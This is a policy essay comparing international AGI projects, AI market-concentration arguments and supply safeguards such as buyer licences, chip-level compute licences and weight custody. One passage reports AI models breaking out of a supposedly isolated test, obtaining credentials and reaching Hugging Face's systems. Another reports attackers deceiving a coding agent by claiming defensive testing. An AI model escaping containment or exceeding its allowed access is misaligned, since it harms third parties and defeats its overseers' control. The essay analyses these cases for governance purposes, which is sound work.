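Belfield, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, examines a partnership in which the US government, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic would pool their money to build very large data centres and train frontier models in them. If past trends continue, he expects a single training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computers to cost about ten times as much as the run. His closest model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, for which several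 governments shared the cost and one company led the work, though he acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

The partnership would begin with a pilot project while private developers carried on. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private companies could still legally train frontier models, but they couldn't get the chips. The plan is feasible because few firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. It would fail if developers learned to train equally good models with much less computing power, and Belfield accepts that his case would then be much weaker.

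Users in member countries could send requests to the partnership's own computers. Alternatively, the partnership could send the weights to a licensed body in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. Belfield compares this to a uranium enrichment plant that supplies power stations under inspection. The comparison is optimistic because a licensed body could copy the weights, which it could not do with uranium.

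He ranks the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and resisting misuse. The national project is the most secure, and the private one is the most feasible because it already exists. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to a debate.

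Much depends on whether the allies could restrain the United States. Belfield expects them to be consulted rather than given votes, so their main power would be to leave and withdraw their money and chip factories. Even without votes, they would make secrecy harder, because a partnership would have to tell its members at least when it planned to train a model and how much computing power it would use. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, by contrast drew on an account that the government hid from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president.

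### An Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. Researchers at Forethought, which studies how the world should handle very advanced AI, have used Intelsat as a model. According to the summary in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the main idea is to give other countries real influence over a few important decisions and leave the rest to the United States.

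Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later, so the project could begin without a rival's consent, which the Baruch Plan needed. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would ban outside training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. That threshold is ten times the FRONTIER Act's.

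| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep the rules | 10% |
| Later members and companies | 23% |

Members would vote in proportion to their equity, except that companies would have no vote. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, when to release a model, and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other founders would together hold only 15% of the votes, so if no later member supported a proposal, the United States would need almost all of those votes to pass it.

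The project would also have technical checks. It would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders so that no country could use them alone. The leaders of every founding country would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. According to the proposal, Washington is unlikely to accept such switches. A milder version would give each founder some of the chips and the ability to destroy only its own.

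The revenue rule is unusual because it is meant to stop rivals rather than restrain sales. Countries outside the project would receive part of the profits and could buy access to its models, but only if they didn't attack members or train large models without permission. A country that broke these rules would lose the money and all AI-related trade with members. That could deter a small country, but a government that expected to build AGI itself might be willing to give up the income. Members would earn more when the project sold more, and the largest share would go to the country that controlled its daily business.

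The author tentatively favours the plan but has become less sure since writing it, partly because AI may improve its own software more slowly than the author once feared, which would make a monopoly less necessary. The original Intelsat also isn't a close precedent for enforcement. Its members could easily see rival satellites, yet private competitors began launching them in the 1980s, and a training run is much easier to hide.

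### One trainer and many sellers

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest a narrower monopoly. One project would do the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, which produces a base model. It would test the model for dangers and then share it with several private companies, which would adapt it and sell access. Sweden's alcohol monopoly is the reverse, with many private producers and a single retailer.

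A fuller version appeared in the online discussion of their essay. The project could train base models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do any further training needed for this work. It could also make AI agents for its own research. More than five companies would turn the base models into products and check that they were safe for particular uses.

Everything else would be off limits to the project, and somebody would watch it closely. It could not:

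- sell products to the public or steer the technology's use for its own benefit
- charge monopoly prices
- use its profits or its AI to lobby politicians or influence public opinion

Hadshar and Davidson also mention limits on advertising, on investing in media companies and on making money at all. This design is the closest of the four to a sole licensed supplier, because the licence would limit the holder to one defined job.

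The ban on lobbying would be easier to enforce than the ban on monopoly prices, because an auditor can find payments to lobbyists in the accounts. To enforce the ban on monopoly prices, a regulator would have to decide what a fair price is, and only the project would know what training cost. If the regulator let the project charge its costs plus 10%, the project could increase its profit by spending more.

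It is also getting harder to separate training a model from adapting it. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the most important way to improve models today. After pre-training, the model tries to solve hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. If the companies could do reinforcement learning freely, they could race to create more dangerous abilities. Reserving it for the project would leave them much less to compete over. They might also compete by relaxing the checks on their own customers, which the monopoly on training would not prevent.

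The project would keep its research agents, which might be the most powerful AI in the world. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a single project from ignoring the rules once it had that much power. According to the comment proposing the bans, nobody has yet shown that they would work.

### One project or several?

Hadshar and Davidson compare having one Western AI project with having several. A single project would have no Western rivals to race against, although its own teams might still race each other. But Hadshar and Davidson think governments could prevent much of the harm from racing by regulating companies instead of merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

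That regulation has not been introduced so far. According to CoinGape, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have supported proposals to pace AI development deliberately, but Trump has rejected a slowdown because of competition with China. The companies' support suggests they find it hard to slow down alone, which makes the case for a single project somewhat stronger than it looked in 2024.

Merging the American AI projects into one could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling all its chips would extend that to twelve. The project could then pause for six months to test a model and still be six months ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, which could reduce the lead to six months again. The merger could also add bureaucracy and reduce innovation. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat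 China, they would find it harder to support a pause.

A single project, like any sole holder of a dangerous good, could afford better security but would be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is more likely to keep the model weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to do so. They add that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

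Their greatest concern is concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing. It would also be under less pressure to sell its best systems to others. Someone inside might secretly train the AI to be loyal to one person, who could use it to seize control of the government. With several projects, a rival might notice, and the plotter wouldn't have the only advanced AI.

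Having several suppliers also protects customers when the government acts against one of them. When Anthropic switched off its best models in June 2026 because of the Commerce Department's letter, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If a sole provider had done the same after receiving such a letter, they would have had no comparable alternative.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is "probably net bad" but say they are very uncertain. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

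Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely they think each disaster is. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who put it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for time to make the technology safe. The Intelsat proposal says that a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is improving very quickly, and that a monopoly would make such a pause easier.

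Another reply is that power is already concentrated. Belfield counts only four or five companies, with their partners, that could afford frontier work in 2024, so he sees a merger as reducing the number of projects from perhaps four to one. That is still a large change, because four companies can expose one another's misconduct, and a customer or employee who has a dispute with one can go to another.

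The Intelsat proposal relies on a coalition of democracies to reduce the risk of dictatorship. Would-be dictators may win power in one democracy, but are unlikely to lead most of them at once. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to rule permanently, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.1%. But this protection would cover only decisions that need a two-thirds majority, because the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide everything else alone.

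### Would the market produce a monopoly anyway?

If AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two, one company may come to dominate the market regardless of government policy. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argues that AI is a natural monopoly because training a model is expensive but answering each additional question is cheap. A company with many users can also collect more data, improve its model and attract still more users.

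Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI of $1 billion for training, $5 billion for answering users' requests and more than $10 billion in revenue. If those figures described the whole market, one firm could serve it for $6 billion. Two firms would each have to train a model, so together would spend $7 billion, about 17% more. By the strict definition this is still a natural monopoly, but the revenue is enough to keep both firms in business.

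Goldstein and Salib also argue that a leading AI developer can't stay far ahead for long. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost $125 million to match two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train a model better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the cheaper training possible. Goldstein and Salib think user data matters much less now that developers rely on reinforcement learning, and note that too much training on users' preferences can make a model flatter people.

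The dispute is partly about which market to examine. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, examine the whole supply chain and report that Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI graphics chips, one Dutch company made the machines needed to produce the smallest chips, and three companies dominated cloud computing. Users of a free model still depend on these suppliers, because they need chips and data centres. Goldstein and Salib discuss only the market for models, but they agree that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated.

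The two sides draw opposite conclusions about regulating market power. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules now, before the leading companies become too powerful to regulate. Their options include requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms, limiting prices, separating different parts of a business and creating public competitors. Goldstein and Salib think that regulating one dominant company the way electricity suppliers are regulated would be a disaster, because officials would have to decide which improvements to pursue in a field where even experts disagree. They advise doing nothing about market power for now, although they support regulating catastrophic risks.

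Neither side argues for a sole provider on safety grounds. But if Goldstein and Salib are right about costs, governments would have to keep out a growing number of cheaper competitors to preserve such a monopoly. Falling costs protect customers from high prices, but they also make dangerous abilities more widely available.

### One model behind everything

Falling costs were also central to an early objection to licensing, made by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They pointed out that malicious developers could ignore a licensing rule. Governments might monitor data centres for large training runs, but they would have to detect ever smaller ones as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to the same standard fell by a factor of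 44. Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing would gain a few years at most. That would not justify permanent surveillance unless defenders could use those years to make the dangerous abilities much less harmful.

They also argued that licensing would create new dangers by leaving only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of products use one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack them all. The model's owner would also have great influence over what people could say to the model and what opinions they heard from it. And licensed companies could use their position to dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology.

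Relying on one model can harm people even when nobody attacks it. Suppose ten employers use separate systems to screen job applications, and each system independently has a 20% chance of rejecting a good candidate. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, that chance is 20%.

Real systems are never fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same text. The companies in the sole-trainer design could reduce the problem by adapting the base model differently, but each would inherit any fault that its adaptation didn't remove. A sole provider that ran the model on its own computers could at least repair a known flaw for every customer at once. With several providers, each would have to make its own repair, but customers could switch providers in the meantime.

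## Which safeguards would work for advanced AI?

Governments could adopt most of the safeguards in a controlled-access regime without merging AI developers into a single provider. But each safeguard worked elsewhere because of a feature of the good or its market, and AI doesn't always share that feature.

Some AI models find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The developer of such a model can run it on its own computers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, and let customers send it requests. General assistants such as ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use every week, sometimes need different treatment, as do biological design models, which propose new genetic sequences or proteins.

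### Exclusive supply

Exclusive supply worked for American plutonium because one owner could hold all of it. Nobody can acquire all the world's ability to find flaws, because another developer can train an equivalent model and publish its weights.

In July 2026, British and American government testers compared leading closed models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes two of the tests. In one, the models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in software that runs code from web pages. The best closed models gained the most serious kind of control in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In the other, the models attacked a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

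The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone can run it.

A developer with such a lead can use it to help defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. A legal monopoly would not prolong the lead much, because it would keep out American competitors but not the Chinese developer Moonshot.

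The case for exclusive supply is weaker still for a general assistant, since most of its uses are harmless and customers benefit from being able to switch suppliers. A long lead would matter more for a biological design model, because a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software repair. But some of these models are already public. For example, Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data and then published the weights.

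### Buyer licences

A pharmacist supplying clozapine could check the patient's blood count, which showed whether white blood cells had fallen dangerously low. The danger from an AI model that finds software flaws depends mostly on what the customer intends to do with them, which no supplier can look up.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The group used ordinary commercial accounts and told the model that the work was defensive testing. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this account comes from Anthropic alone and that nobody has independently confirmed how well the campaign worked.

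Stricter identity checks would have made the deception harder, but a state can set up a respectable-looking security firm to pass them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetting programmes check who the customer is and what work they say they do. A supplier could also require proof that the customer controls a live system before its model probes that system. Website owners already prove that they control an address, often by placing a code on the site, before they receive a security certificate.

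This would not work for open-source software, because an attacker can download the program and examine a private copy. The supplier could instead report any flaw to the program's maintainers first and give the customer the details after they fix it.

Buyer licences are probably the most useful control that suppliers of flaw-finding models have over their customers today, especially if each licence names the targets it covers. Licensing every user of a general assistant would intrude on a billion people to find a few dangerous ones, so it makes more sense to require a licence only for the most sensitive subjects. Biological design models suit licensing better because they have fewer legitimate users, many of whom already work in regulated laboratories. A design is also harmless until somebody makes it, so companies that make DNA to order can check the buyer again.

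### Quantity limits

Sweden's ration book limited how many litres of spirits a person could buy, because the harm rose with the amount they drank. The harm from AI depends much less on how much a person uses it, because one answer can do more damage than a million others.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a model's full attempt to attack a simulated company cost about £65. Suppose a bank spends £5,000 a month using a model to check its own systems. A spending cap high enough to let the bank continue would also let an attacker with a similar account make about 77 attempts a month.

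AI companies already cap usage, but not mainly for safety. OpenAI (2025) said it had to limit use because it couldn't meet demand. Such caps can still slow down someone who is copying a model by collecting its answers or attacking many targets at once, so they are worth using alongside monitoring, but not in place of it.

Limits on the amount of computing make more sense for training, because that amount is a rough guide to what a model may be able to do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such limits into AI chips. Each chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that could monitor the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys that identify the chip and could permanently disable it.

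Suppose a government requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The second processors would record how many operations had gone into each intermediate result and pass on a signed total. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 5 units of work to one result, its record would show 10. When the total reached the threshold, the processors would check for an operating licence, a digital permission signed by the authority, and block further training if there wasn't one.

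The licence would expire after a fixed time, so the authority could stop a chip by refusing to renew it. An owner could block a message telling a chip to shut down, but could not forge a renewal. With a three-month licence, a chip could keep running for almost three months after the authority decided to stop it. A one-week licence would stop it sooner, but any fault in the renewal system that lasted a week would also stop everyone else's work, much as iPLEDGE's new website interrupted acne treatment.

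If every use of a chip needed a licence, the licensing authority could shut down the chips of any owner it disliked. Petrie and colleagues suggest two protections. The chips could always run some basic tasks without a licence, such as work on small groups of chips, and a licence could require signatures from several governments.

These chips still couldn't detect whether someone looking for a flaw meant to repair it or exploit it. A developer might also train several smaller models separately and combine them, although the result would probably be worse than one large model. The limits would not apply to chips without the extra processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect the work to take several years.

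Operating licences are therefore worth developing for large training runs, but they can't control today's flaw-finding models. They would also miss many biological models. Evo 2, for instance, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 2% of the example threshold of 10²⁶.

### Advertising limits

Advertising restrictions are most useful when promotion persuades people to start using a harmful good or to use more of it. Attackers would want a flaw-finding model anyway, so an advertising ban would do little to keep it from them.

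A developer may nevertheless have a reason to advertise how dangerous its model is. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI companies need enormous investment and that alarming announcements help them attract attention. The claims may still be true, as the government tests of hacking ability suggest. A sensible rule would require independent testing of any such claim used to sell a product. Consumer law already lets regulators act against some untested claims. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's.

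Advertising matters more for general assistants, which now carry advertisements for other companies' products. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than $1 a year for each weekly user, so the business has plenty of room to grow. By 21 October, ChatGPT's advertising service was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements appear only on the free plan and the cheap Go plan (Geo News, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries*, 2026).

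OpenAI promises to label advertisements in ChatGPT clearly, keep them separate from its answers and not let them influence those answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI also said that during the first test it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near subjects such as health and politics. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a chatbot can reliably recognise sensitive subjects among billions of personal questions. The center also asks how users could trust a model if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue.

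These concerns are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers have changed. Researchers could check by asking the same questions many times from accounts with and without advertisements. Comparing the answers would reveal a bias that appears only alongside advertisements, but not one that training had built into every account's answers.

Free users of ChatGPT can refuse advertisements, but they then get fewer messages a day. OpenAI can show more advertisements when people use the chatbot more, so it gains from longer conversations, even with people who already rely on the chatbot too much. Governments therefore have good reason to turn AI assistant companies' promises about children and sensitive subjects into law.

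### Revenue rules

Disinterested management worked in Gothenburg once neither the shareholders nor the bar staff gained much from selling more spirits. AI companies often charge business customers by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so they earn more when those customers use the model more.

Suppose a supplier charges $10 to check a program for flaws, and the check costs $4 to run. The supplier makes $6 on one check and $60 on ten checks of the same program, even if the last nine find nothing. Refusing a doubtful customer who wanted 1,000 checks would cost it $6,000 in profit. With a subscription of $20 a month, the supplier would make $16 from a customer who ran one check a month and lose money on anyone who ran more than five, so it would want more subscribers but less use by each.

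A fixed yearly fee for each organisation would also remove the gain from extra checks. But the supplier would still profit from admitting more organisations, so the pay of the staff who vet them should not depend on sales. An AI company could make both changes without waiting for a law.

OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). An investor of $10 million could therefore receive $1 billion. At the Gothenburg company's 6% a year, that would have taken about 1,667 years. Until investors reached the cap, they gained from extra sales just as they would in any other company. A better safeguard was probably OpenAI's rule that only directors without a financial stake could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

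In May 2025 OpenAI said it would drop its profit cap, explaining that the cap had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not with many competing companies. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also expected that greater access to capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier. A cap is hard for one company to keep when investors can choose a competitor that offers unlimited returns. OpenAI's reasoning suggests that profit caps work better when there is a sole supplier or when a rule applies them to every developer.

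Under the structure announced in October 2025, all owners hold ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had 26%, Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's board and oversees safety. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. So the Foundation, which might have to delay a profitable model, has a strong financial interest in the company's growth. It would have received the excess profits under the old structure too, but now it gains from any rise in the company's value.

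Bernie Sanders's proposed public stake in AI companies would create a similar conflict for a much larger group. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would take half the shares of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue (TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*). The president would nominate the commission's seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commission could use its votes to block decisions that would hurt the public. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also says he wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board.

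*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. If the commission delayed a dangerous model and the fund lost a tenth of its value, each person's payment would fall by about $100 a year. Gothenburg's taxpayers had the same conflict of interest when profits from spirits reduced their taxes. The public could have the votes without this conflict if the fund's income went into the general budget and no payment depended on it, although the treasury would still want the money.

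TAG24 notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10%. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) considered Sanders's bill unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. Some Democrats also criticize the proposal. *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) quotes Senator John Fetterman as saying the idea sounded "communist".

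Even a small public stake may weaken regulation if a company can use shares to buy gentler treatment. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion in July, as an attempt to appease President Trump.

### Custody and inspection

Material accounting, which works for plutonium, can't reveal that somebody has copied a model's weights. Inspectors could instead measure how much data leaves the building. A flaw-finding model with 2.8 trillion weights, as many as Kimi K3, would take up 2.8 terabytes if each weight were stored in one byte. If the network equipment let out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 280 days to copy the model over the network. The same limit would still allow more than a billion words of answers a day. A network limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a storage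 drive, so the supplier would also need locked rooms, staff vetting and a rule that nobody handles the weights alone.

A flaw-finding model can also cause damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had broken out of a test environment the company believed was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that the models had "gone rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They also argue that regulators focus too much on the terms on which companies release models and too little on how companies run them.

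Inspection therefore has to begin during development. Inspectors need to know where every copy of the weights is, who can access it, and what a model can connect to during testing. The closest existing practice is the companies' own security, which outside auditors may eventually check under the September accord.

For a model that finds software flaws, protecting the weights from theft should come before other safeguards, because a thief with a copy can ignore buyer licences and usage caps. The same applies to a general assistant such as Fable 5, because stealing it would also give the thief the underlying model it shares with Mythos 5. Guarding a biological model no longer helps once its weights are published, so it would be better to inspect laboratories and DNA suppliers.

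### Reviewing the supplier's conduct

The European consistency test works because a court can compare a monopoly's conduct with its stated aim and end the monopoly if the two don't match. No court can do this to an AI company, which can also rewrite its aims.

In 2019 OpenAI said it was focusing exclusively on new technology, not commercial products. It now sells advertising in 89 countries. Altman wrote in 2025 that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought only a few trusted people should have AI, but that the company now wanted to give it to everyone. There may be good reasons for both changes, but a regulator can't judge a licence holder by an aim the holder is free to change.

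Outside review has influenced OpenAI at least once. Its nonprofit kept control of the company in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The attorneys general had some power because they supervise charities, but most AI companies aren't controlled by a charity.

A licence for a model that finds software flaws could set the aim of getting those flaws repaired before attackers use them. The supplier would then publish how many flaws it had found, how many the software makers had repaired, and how long different kinds of applicants waited for access. Suppose the supplier found 10,000 flaws and doubled its number of paying customers, while software makers repaired only 1,000 of the flaws. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the supplier was putting sales ahead of security, and require it to fund repairs before giving anyone else access.

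Governments could begin this kind of review soon because it needs no new technology, only published figures and a body with power over the licence. The same test should apply to governments, so if officials restrict one company's model because it is dangerous, they should treat equally capable models the same way. A general assistant is harder to review because it has so many purposes, but a biological design model could have an aim almost as specific as a flaw-finder's, such as helping approved laboratories develop treatments.

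| Safeguard | What made it work elsewhere | Does a hosted flaw-finding model meet the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive supply | The supplier could acquire nearly all of the good | Only until others build an equivalent | Use a temporary lead, but don't create a monopoly |
| Buyer licences | The seller could check something related to the danger | Partly, since targets are easier to check than intentions | Use now, and license named targets |
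| Quantity limits | Harm rose with the amount used | No for use, roughly yes for training | Cap use to support monitoring, and develop chip licences |
| Advertising limits | Promotion created demand | No | Low priority here, but important for assistants |
| Revenue rules | Nobody who sold gained from selling more | No, but a company could arrange it | Charge fixed fees and separate vetting from sales |
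| Custody and inspection | Theft or movement left a trace | Yes for data leaving the building, no for the stock | Do this first |
| Review of conduct | An independent body could end the exclusive right | Not yet | Introduce with any licence |

### Countries that depend on a foreign supplier

The supplier and its government would control most of these safeguards, which is a problem for countries without a frontier developer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to them without notice. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

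Satellite navigation is a precedent for countries building their own version of a technology that another state controls. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo despite being a US ally, and China built BeiDou. Copying frontier AI would be harder because a country would have to keep paying for new models as the old ones fell behind. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

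A country can buy some protection for much less. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that equipment for running models domestically would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They put the cost of adapting an open-weight model to a national language at less than $10 million, and of testing models and training staff at tens of millions a year. They recommend that a country use two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and store an open-weight model domestically. The country would also need enough computers to run the model. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. A model like that could review code and sort security alerts, but it would be worse than the best closed models at finding and exploiting difficult flaws.

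Relying on open-weight models as a backup conflicts with the aim of restricting access. As these models improve, they become a better backup for allies, but they also shorten the head start that defenders get from restricting a closed model. In July, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which could make both allies' main supply and their backup subject to American rules.

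Allied governments can also negotiate. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for cutting off access, prior consultation, exemptions for allied defenders and remedies if a supplier withdraws. They acknowledge that they are generalising from one episode, in June, which may have been an exception. But giving notice and exempting hospitals and power companies would place little burden on the United States, even if it never cut off access again.

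The secure chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could eventually offer a firmer guarantee. A developer could put an encrypted model on these chips in an ally's own data centre. The ally could use the model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. That guarantee would fail if the chips also needed an operating licence that only the US government could renew.
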